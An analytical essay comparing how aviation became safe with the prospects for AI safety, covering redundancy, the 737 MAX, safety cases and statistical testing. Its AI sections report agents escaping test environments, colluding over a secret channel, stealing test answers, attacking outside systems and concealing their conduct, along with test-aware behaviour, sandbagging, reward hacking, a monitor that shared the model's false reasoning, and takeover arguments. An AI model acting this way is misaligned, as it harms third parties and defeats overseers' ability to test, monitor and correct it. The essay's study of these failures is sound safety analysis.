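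In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The aircraft could fly on its other two engines, but the pilots needed hydraulics to steer. Although the three hydraulic systems had separate pumps and fluid, shrapnel cut the pipes of all three. The crew steered the aircraft to a crash landing by varying the power of the remaining engines, and more than half of those on board survived. In another case, a Lockheed L-1011 had three separate engines, but the same mechanics serviced them all and refitted their oil lines without the rings that stop leaks.

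More backups can even make an aircraft less safe. Downer imagines a very unreliable aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of a crash is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four. The aircraft with four engines almost never loses all of them, but it has twice as many that might explode.

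Engineers make backups less likely to fail together by keeping them apart and building them differently, for instance by using both air pressure and radar to measure altitude. Downer reports that different designs fail together less often than identical ones, but more often than they would if their failures were independent. So redundancy makes aircraft safer, but by less than multiplying the backups' failure probabilities would suggest.

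### Downer's aviation paradox

A regulator that approves a new airliner therefore relies on tests that are far too short and calculations that assume too much independence. Yet the airliners it approves are about as reliable as it predicted. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) tries to explain why.

He argues that tests have a more fundamental problem than their length, because engineers have to decide which features of real use a test must copy. To test whether a jet engine can survive bird strikes, they fire freshly killed birds into it, because thawed ones have lost moisture. They still disagree about which species to use, how many and at what speed. De Havilland's engineers made a similar judgement when they reused their fuselage section. Errors in these judgements rarely matter for ordinary products, but a single oversight that destroys an aircraft once in 10 million hours makes a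 claim of one failure in a billion hours wrong by a factor of 100.

Airliners are unusual because people can check the predicted failure rates once the aircraft are in service. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, some for 20 hours a day. If a design has 100 possible catastrophic failures and each occurs at the permitted rate, one of them should happen about every 10 million flight hours. The fleet of a popular model can fly that much in a year. Downer finds that, except for Concorde, the records of modern airliners agree with the regulators' predictions.

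He argues that regulators really base these predictions on how earlier aircraft performed, although their paperwork suggests that they use tests and models. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, then assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones.

This works only because manufacturers change their aircraft slowly, which Downer calls design stability. Fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands through computers, and lightweight composite materials both promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades. Radically different shapes might also save fuel, but no manufacturer has put one into airline service.

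Design stability also lets engineers accumulate lessons, many of them specific. Investigators might learn how metal cracks around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, but that lesson is little use if the next aircraft has no such rivets. On Downer's account, regulators can predict an aircraft's reliability if they have a long record from similar designs. Engineers also have to investigate failures and correct the design to improve that reliability.

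Some historians of engineering think this worry about knowledge matters little. Walter Vincenti argued that engineers want what is useful more than what is true, and Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer accepts this for most technology. A machine that fails once in 10,000 hours works most of the time, but if airliners failed catastrophically that often, the world's jets would have had nearly 8,000 such failures in 2025. An engineer can build a good bridge or telephone without near-certainty, but anyone who says that something fails only once in a billion hours is claiming to be nearly certain.

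An easier objection is that Downer makes airliners sound more static than they are. Airbus sorts jets into four generations, and the newer ones have much better records. Over the past ten years, jets with electronic cockpit displays and better navigation, which appeared around 1980, had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, while fly-by-wire jets, which date from 1988, had 0.04. Fly-by-wire computers stop pilots from accidentally pushing the aircraft beyond its limits, and Airbus credits these computers with a 91% fall in fatal accidents caused by loss of control. If manufacturers had kept the designs of the 1960s, many more people would have died.

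Airbus has an interest in this comparison, because its aircraft made 79% of the flights by fly-by-wire jets in 2025. Older aircraft also do different work, and two of the fatal accidents Airbus counted for 2025 involved cargo jets more than 30 years old. But the difference is large, and the technology plausibly explains much of it. Downer can reply that fly-by-wire had a long military record first. Even so, the first airliner to use it throughout, the Airbus A320, had three fatal crashes in its first four years, partly because crews were still learning to work with its automation. New technology made flying safer in the long run, after a dangerous early period.

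Nobody can test how many more aircraft would have crashed if the industry had been bolder. Downer points to military aircraft, whose designs change faster and which are far less reliable. But military aircraft also do more dangerous things, so the comparison is only modest evidence.

### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, differed so radically from ordinary jets that much of engineers' experience with them no longer applied. It cruised at 1,354 mph, more than twice as fast as today's airliners. That speed required a new wing shape, which made the plane land at a steep angle, so it needed unusual landing gear and a nose that tilted to let the pilots see the runway. It also needed heat-resistant alloys and flew much higher than other airliners.

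Concorde crashed at many times the rate of other jets at the time. Only 14 ever entered service, and by Downer's count they made about 50,000 flights. One crashed, outside Paris in July 2000, which works out to 20 crashes per million flights. People remember Concorde as safe because it crashed only once. Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about its safety and would probably have refused to certify it if the British and French governments had not wanted it so badly.

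One crash in 50,000 flights is very little evidence about the crash rate, because it is statistically compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 110 crashes per million flights. The bottom of that range is no worse than the rate for ordinary jets of the period. The cause of the crash supports Downer better than the crash rate does. A strip of metal on the runway burst a tyre, a piece of the tyre hit the wing, and leaking fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had burst dozens of times before, and debris had punctured its fuel tanks several times. With so few aircraft, engineers had fewer incidents to learn from, and they did not fully solve this problem until after the fatal crash.

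Downer wrote about airliners largely because supporters of nuclear power cite them, arguing that people learned to build safe jets and so can build safe reactors. Reactors are similarly complex and also need a regulator's approval before use, but only about 400 were operating in 2011. Downer says that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be only a tenth of what is needed to confirm the reliability that regulators require.

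Reactors also differ much more than airliners do. Some use pressurised water, others boiling water or gas, and engineers adapt each plant to the earthquakes and floods it may face. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts elsewhere said that accidents in those designs revealed little about their own plants. Downer points out that if an accident at a different kind of reactor is irrelevant, so are the years that such reactors have run without one.

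A nuclear regulator therefore has to predict reliability from tests and models, which an aviation regulator only appears to do. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown for every 3,000 years of reactor operation, a much higher rate than official assessments had predicted. This shows that a good record in aviation is not evidence of a low failure rate elsewhere. It does not show that nuclear power is too dangerous to use, since coal also kills people and reactor engineers do learn from accidents. After Fukushima, for example, they are unlikely to put all the backup generators underground again. Downer wants governments to plan for large nuclear accidents instead of treating them as too unlikely to consider.

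### Investigators, reports and groundings

Airlines and manufacturers learn from all this flying largely because investigators collect the lessons from accidents. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the country where an accident happens must arrange an investigation. Its purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline, but it can only recommend changes, not order them.

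The system is less complete than its reputation suggests. For accidents from 2019 to 2023, IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of reports as the convention requires. The figure was 81% in Russia and its neighbours but only 19% in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate of any region.

Investigators also want to know about accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. The crew told their airline, which warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

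The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes, including their own. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for an unintentional violation that they report promptly. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA was a good choice because it does not license pilots and cannot punish them. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot show how common a problem is, but they can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone.

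Regulators can also ground an entire type of aircraft. The FAA grounded the DC-10 in 1979 after one lost an engine and crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. In 2013 it grounded Boeing's new 787 after batteries overheated on two of the planes, although nobody had died. In November 2025 an engine came off an MD-11 cargo jet during takeoff in Louisville, killing at least 14 people, and the FAA grounded the type within days. A grounding costs airlines and manufacturers a lot of money, so they have a strong reason to avoid one. Grounding the planes also prevents more deaths while investigators look for the cause, if the regulator acts soon enough.

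### The 737 MAX

The regulator acted too late on the Boeing 737 MAX. The 737 first flew in 1967. When Boeing updated it in the 2010s, it fitted larger engines and mounted them further forward, which in some conditions made the nose tend to rise. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down automatically. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

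On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down again and again until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checking, because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. From 2009, staff in a Boeing unit approved much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 survey of the unit, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

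During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but the safety assessment it gave the FAA still had the lower figure. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds. This allowed it to grade the failure as less than catastrophic, and so to rely on a single sensor. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2019 an international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

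Design stability made the problem harder to see. The FAA certified the MAX as an amended version of the original 737, so it focused on what had changed. That is reasonable when the changes are small and the regulator understands them. But Downer points out in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that no rule can perfectly define a light modification. Regulators depend on the manufacturer's judgement, and Boeing had a commercial reason to make the changes look small, because airlines did not want to pay for simulator training.

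After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. As with the Comet, a second crash happened before engineers had fixed the problem, although this time investigators already suspected the cause. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, in Ethiopia, and Europe did so a day later. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, after most of the world had done so.

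Delegation became dangerous when the FAA no longer understood a critical system well enough to notice what Boeing's staff had missed or left out. Delegation alone does not explain the crashes, since the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became safer, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any inspector could.

The MAX stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and can push the nose down only once each time they detect a problem. Congress tightened the rules on delegation, and the FAA took over the final inspection of each new MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon because workers had not put back the four bolts that hold it in place, though nobody died. Downer found this more worrying than a subtle design flaw, since fitting bolts is among the easiest parts of making an aircraft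 safe. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing sign off some of its new aircraft again, in alternate weeks.

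## Do the conditions that made flying safe hold for AI?

Engineers could make flying safe by trial and error because several conditions held. A crash killed a limited number of people, investigators could usually find out what had happened, and each new aircraft was much like the last. Backup systems mostly failed independently of each other, engineers understood the machine fairly well, and an aircraft didn't behave differently because someone was testing it. AI meets one or two of these conditions better than aviation does, but it hardly meets some of the others.

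### The 2026 incidents

People on both sides cite the AI agents that got out of control in 2026. In July, a group of agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate and together did what none could have done alone. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) adds that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and that some tried to conceal their behaviour.

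Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents during cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

Others take a similar view to LeCun, who blames badly designed sandboxes. Forlini notes that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the Hugging Face hack the responsibility of OpenAI's management. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks agents can be contained and says AI is "completely in our control".

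On containment, Anthropic largely agrees with LeCun. It believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying mostly on a single layer of defence. OpenAI's case fits LeCun's view less well, because its agents got out of a sealed environment through a flaw that nobody knew about. LeCun could reply that this is what he means by "leaky", but it is hard to call a flaw totally preventable when its owner doesn't know it exists.

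His other claim, that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, is weaker. Nobody asked Mythos 5 to attack outsiders. It kept stating that the systems around it were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic's researchers reran it with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A human security tester who did this could not blame whoever had made the access possible.

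Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the Hugging Face attack implied. Forlini also mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who agrees with LeCun that AI labs are bad at cybersecurity, but considers this one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". Both views can be true. Most air crashes are preventable too. Boeing could have avoided the 737 MAX crashes, for example, by using both sensors. Whether people prevent further accidents depends on what they can learn from earlier ones.

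### Would people survive the first serious failure?

A faulty aircraft design usually comes to light one crash at a time, but faulty software can fail everywhere at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* as a case of severe harm from a single change that had passed ordinary checks. Copies of an AI model also share their flaws, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw or correct every copy at once, while repairing a fleet of aircraft can take months.

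That advantage disappears if a model can stop its makers from withdrawing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that engineers would then have no second chance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. While an AI is too weak to overpower people, engineers can study its failures and correct them.
2. At some point an AI becomes strong enough to succeed if it tries to take over.
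3. Nobody can safely test their methods under that condition beforehand, because the test would be the real thing.
4. If the methods fail, nobody is left to correct them.

Space probes have a milder form of this problem, because engineers who lose one can build another. They can test a probe on the ground but can't bring it back for repairs after launch. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, and investigators could only infer the cause.

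The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, accepts part of this argument but thinks people often make it carelessly. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they won't learn from the mistake if the water contains deadly poison, but they don't worry because poison is very unlikely. So having no second chance is alarming only if there is a separate reason to expect failure. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practising in less dangerous conditions that are similar enough, as they did with the Moon landing.

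The disagreement is therefore about whether practice on weaker AI is similar enough to dealing with stronger AI. Carlsmith thinks the most important reason to doubt this is that an AI, unlike a rocket, might actively work against attempts to learn its motives.

He also asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. He distinguishes four situations in which AI would be able to disempower everyone:

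| Who would have to seek power | How people might avoid the situation |
|---|---|
| One AI, acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Several AIs, working together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them coordinating |
| Several AIs at about the same time, without coordinating | Very hard, since cutting off communication doesn't help |
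| Several AIs over a long period, without coordinating | Easier, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly prevent any one AI from being able to take over alone, and should try to. Preventing several from being able to do it together is harder, because people may need powerful AIs to defend themselves against other powerful AIs. He suggested denying AIs unmonitored ways to communicate. OpenAI had tried something similar with its 700 agents, and it failed. Those agents were nowhere near able to take over the world, so the failure is little evidence of how close such a danger is, but it shows that isolating agents is harder than it sounds.

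*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that Yudkowsky's case doesn't justify a probability above 98%. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to keep learning from mistakes. It argues that even if nobody can reliably build an aligned model, developers might be able to catch misaligned ones and fix them, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. This is the closest thing in AI safety to LeCun's iterative refinement. As with every other safety measure, though, engineers can test the bumpers only on models too weak to evade them.

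Yudkowsky and Soares are right that learning from failure could stop working at some point. The history of aviation doesn't show otherwise, because no crash has ever threatened the investigators. But Yudkowsky and Soares need another argument to show that failure is likely at that point.

### What investigators can see

An airliner crash is public, and a treaty requires an investigation. Incidents involving AI agents sometimes become public only because outsiders discover them. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been active on a German-language coding wiki since mid-May and had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits there. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI responded that there was not yet a clear standard for reporting such incidents. The researchers,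 who call themselves the Nightingale collective, then found traces of the agents on several more websites, according to Fortune (2026).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled its list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, mostly from what companies have published. It warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI voluntarily invited outside investigators. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' secret message board. The report appeared about six weeks after the attack, well within the year that aviation's rules allow for a final report. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators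 to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. An airline can't limit crash investigators in this way. Anthropic, also voluntarily, has since given METR broader access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents.

AI investigators have one large advantage over air accident investigators. They can read a transcript of everything a model did, often with its written reasoning, and rerun the model from any point in the transcript with one detail changed. Air accident investigators cannot repeat a crash in this way. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but when researchers reran it, the model continued the attack in most runs.

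The written reasoning can mislead people, though. In July Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said.

### Slow change, and AI as a normal technology

Airliners change slowly, so old lessons stay useful. The four Anthropic incidents involved four different models, and the company was already testing newer ones by the time it published its analysis. It had studied the earliest incident less closely, partly because it found that incident late and partly because the model involved was an early version of an older model, trained on a significantly different mix of tasks. Downer's point about rivets, that a lesson about one design may not apply to the next, becomes relevant to AI after a few months rather than a few decades.

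Some lessons do carry over. In a simulated task modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while two newer models did such things about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement between successive models, but no aviation regulator would accept a 30% rate.

AI companies can also slow down when they choose to. Models learn to act as agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for succeeding. If a task has a loophole, a model may learn to cheat. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing these practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. This briefly gave Anthropic design stability, but no outside body required the freeze or decided when it should end.

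In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that how fast models improve matters less than it seems. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, not something like a separate species. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a forecast about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

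The forecast relies on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's set of slides based on the essay, describes a "big gap between models and products". A new model may come out every few months, but a hospital needs years to change how it works. If society adopts AI that slowly, people will find many of its failures while the damage is small. That would give AI something like the long service record of airliners, even if the models kept changing.

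In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that AI's effects may be gradual "at first" without making it a normal technology. The blogger concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but thinks it matters more whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and answers yes. The slow pace of change in hospitals is poor evidence against this much larger claim, but the claim is a judgement about the future too.

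The 2026 incidents expose a gap in the idea that slow adoption will protect people, because they happened during tests, before any hospital or bank had adopted anything. An AI company can also use its own models before customers do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the remedies were ordinary. Anthropic responded with better isolation, clearer instructions and monitoring that can intervene immediately, none of which required a scientific breakthrough.

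### Backups that share a mistake

Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely, and a different set of filters would have blocked two.

Another kind of monitor reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, looking for sabotage and recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same false conclusion, that the systems were simulated and nobody was being harmed. This is a common-cause failure, since the same faulty reasoning misled both the model and its monitor, just as the same cloud of ash made all four engines fail.

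Human backups also failed. In some cases, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed warnings about flawed practice tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn more generally against treating AI systems like human employees. If one employee has a dangerous idea, most of their colleagues probably won't have it at the same time, but copies of a model are far more likely to make the same mistake. They also work too fast and produce too much for people to check.

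A checker that resembles the system it checks can still be useful. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 Risk Report. The model first noted that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It then wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic called its criticisms fair. Engineers could make such checks more independent by using another company's model, or a simple rule that blocks an action regardless of the reasoning behind it.

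### Do engineers know why a model does what it does?

Engineers build an aircraft from parts whose behaviour they can mostly calculate. A frontier model's behaviour comes instead from training, which adjusts an enormous number of internal values until the model does well at its tasks. Researchers then try to work out what it has learned.

Anthropic looked for the cause of what it calls biased reasoning, a model's habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It found no single root cause, and its pre-release tests had not shown how severe the problem was. Its researchers also examined the model's internal activity, which "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Air investigators often start with evidence this thin, but they can usually gather more.

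The company did get further with an experiment. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real practice tasks that models could cheat at. In simulated scenarios, the retrained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did nothing as bad. As in the Farnborough water tank, the researchers reproduced a failure by applying the suspected cause. Their result is less conclusive, because they had no equivalent of the wreckage from the actual accident to compare it with, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause.

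Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but he titled his essay on the subject *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Both can be true because people can observe that a model behaves well without knowing why, and without knowing why, they have little basis for predicting how a much more capable model will behave. Aviation regulators can rely on the long record of similar aircraft, but AI developers have no comparable record.

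### A million clean tests

Suppose a company gives a model a million tests and it never does anything seriously harmful. The company can then say with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule, that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 serious failures a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the company would need 3 billion tests with no serious failures.

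Running that many tests on an aircraft part would be infeasible, but an AI company can do it, at some expense, because it can run many tests at once and use software to check the results. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of further incidents.

More seriously, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose one use in a thousand is unlike anything the company tested. The million clean tests give no information about those uses. If the model failed in all of them, its overall failure rate would be one in a thousand, more than 300 times the supposed limit, and another billion tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

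Anthropic's figures show how much the conditions matter:

| What Anthropic examined | Runs that attacked outside systems, or took severely harmful actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | about 1 in 69 million |
| About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 6 | about 1 in 23,500 |
| A simulated task modelled on the incidents, given to Mythos 5 | not stated | about 8 in 10 |

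The rows cover different models, and Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, so the rates are rough. But a company could truthfully quote the rate in the first row as its failure rate, and a critic could quote the one in the last row. Neither rate helps much in predicting how the model will behave in an untested situation.

The arithmetic gets worse if a model can recognise tests. Suppose it would cause harm in a fraction *q* of real uses, but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *r* of them. The tests then reveal harm at a rate of only *q* × (1 − *r*). A million clean tests show that

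*q* × (1 − *r*) < 3 ÷ 1,000,000

If the model never recognises a test, *q* is below 3 in a million, as before. If it recognises 99% of them, *q* could be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 harmful uses a day. If it recognises every test, *q* could be anything.

Ordinary machines can also behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

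There is some evidence that being observed changes how AI models behave. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In simulations, Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved better in a real situation, in which case the tests exaggerate the danger. But Mythos 5 was on the real internet when it said that its surroundings were simulated.

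### What a European regulator will consider

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deals with these problems mainly by limiting what it will consider. It published detailed guidance on machine learning in aircraft in 2024, and in November 2025 it began turning its approach into proposed rules. It sorts systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by pointing out a runway. Level 2 systems work alongside a person who stays in charge. Level 3 systems act largely or entirely on their own, and the 2024 guidance does not cover them.

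Under the guidance, a developer must first define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as which runways it must recognise and in what weather. The developer then shows that the training data cover those conditions and tests the system on data not used in training. The model has to stop learning before it goes into service, so that the version in the aircraft is the one the developer tested. The guidance also does not cover reinforcement learning.

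This is a sensible way to approve a camera that finds runways, but a frontier agent falls outside EASA's guidance because it can act on its own and learned many of its skills through reinforcement learning. Even if EASA extended the guidance to cover autonomy and reinforcement learning, nobody could list the conditions in which people will use a general-purpose model. The industry LeCun cites as an example therefore has no established way to approve such an agent, though this doesn't prove that such agents are dangerous.

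### Hazard analysis

The methods that safety engineers use before certification may be easier to transfer to AI. The engineers first list hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm from each. They remove a hazard if they can. Otherwise they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a named person has to accept the remaining risk. They record all this in a hazard log throughout the system's life.

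Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply these steps to a model that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Developers can't remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, they add further safeguards and then record what risk remains. AI companies already do much of this piecemeal. The paper mentions work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from over 10% to under 1%. A safety engineer would then ask who has accepted the remaining risk, and on what grounds.

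Extinction is hard to fit into this scheme. Feakins and colleagues recognise that multiplying a tiny probability by a limitless harm gives a limitless risk. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained. But if the possible loss is limitless, no cost is too great and the principle gives no reason to stop. Somebody still has to judge how likely extinction is, which brings back the dispute about the 10% figure.

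Other methods look for failures that can happen without any component breaking. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system and ask how each control could go wrong. For example, a person who approves the code an AI agent writes might approve a harmful change, reject it after the agent has run it, or stop checking once they trust the agent. STPA suits the Anthropic incidents, in which no component failed, but somebody set up a connection wrongly and nobody checked.

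### Safety cases for frontier models

In a safety case, developers argue step by step that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. British regulators introduced the idea for nuclear plants in 1965, and several AI companies have adopted it. Feakins and colleagues think these companies have kept the name but dropped much of the method. Developers of frontier models tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. The researchers write that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

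Google DeepMind published one of the clearest examples of a safety case, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to understand its own situation and be able to deceive its overseers as skilfully as the best humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. With a case like this, a developer doesn't have to prove that a model has good motives, which would be much harder.

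Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, a team that included experienced safety engineers, spent about four person-months reviewing it. They found the tests moderately good evidence that the model did badly at the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires such skilful deception. CrowdStrike caused enormous losses without trying to deceive anyone, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading by its software. These accidents show that ordinary oversight can miss a very costly change, though they aren't evidence of what a scheming model could do.

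The review holds DeepMind to a demanding standard. It says it is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or wrote it as research, and it praises the company for publishing it. The review's concern about how long the case will stay valid is harder to answer, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the argument depends on models lacking. An airliner's safety case does not have this problem, since manufacturers are not trying to make their next aircraft better at evading inspection.

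Anthropic publishes broader assessments, such as its February *Risk Report* (2026). The report's argument about sabotage draws partly on experience with earlier models, much as aviation regulators draw on earlier aircraft. METR (2026) reviewed a different part of the report, on the danger from models that automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It found the report's own evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small survey of how people used the model and counted a missing answer as a "no".

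In August Anthropic changed its February rating of the overall risk its models then posed from "very low" to "low". It had discovered that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors exchanged messages with its models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse. The February report had not considered those platforms, so no amount of testing its argument would have exposed the gap.

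A good safety case can show that a particular model probably lacks a particular ability for now, and it gives outsiders an argument to challenge. None published so far comes close to showing that a frontier model is as reliable as an airliner. In the later paper *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say this would take a "massive" increase in rigour and evidence. They also worry that companies now produce safety cases in a hurry and with the help of AI, so a company may have a convincing one that nobody there understands. They propose that whoever approves a model should have to explain the argument, predict how the system will behave, and write down what they do not understand and whether it matters.

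## Which policies does each comparison make look appropriate?

Anyone who takes policy from one of these comparisons gets ready-made answers to several practical questions.

| | If AI is like an asteroid | If AI is like an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Governments, together | Manufacturers, under a regulator |
| When | Before it arrives | Before each new model enters service, and after each accident |
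| At what cost | Almost any price is worth paying | Testing, some delay and an occasional grounding |
| What counts as success | The disaster never happens | Serious accidents become very rare |
| What people may overlook | AI's benefits, and people who would misuse it | Failures that nobody can undo, and the option of not building the machine |

The asteroid comparison leaves out what people lose if AI comes later. The aviation comparison doesn't cover the option of forgoing AI altogether, because aviation regulators can refuse a design but take for granted that people will go on flying.

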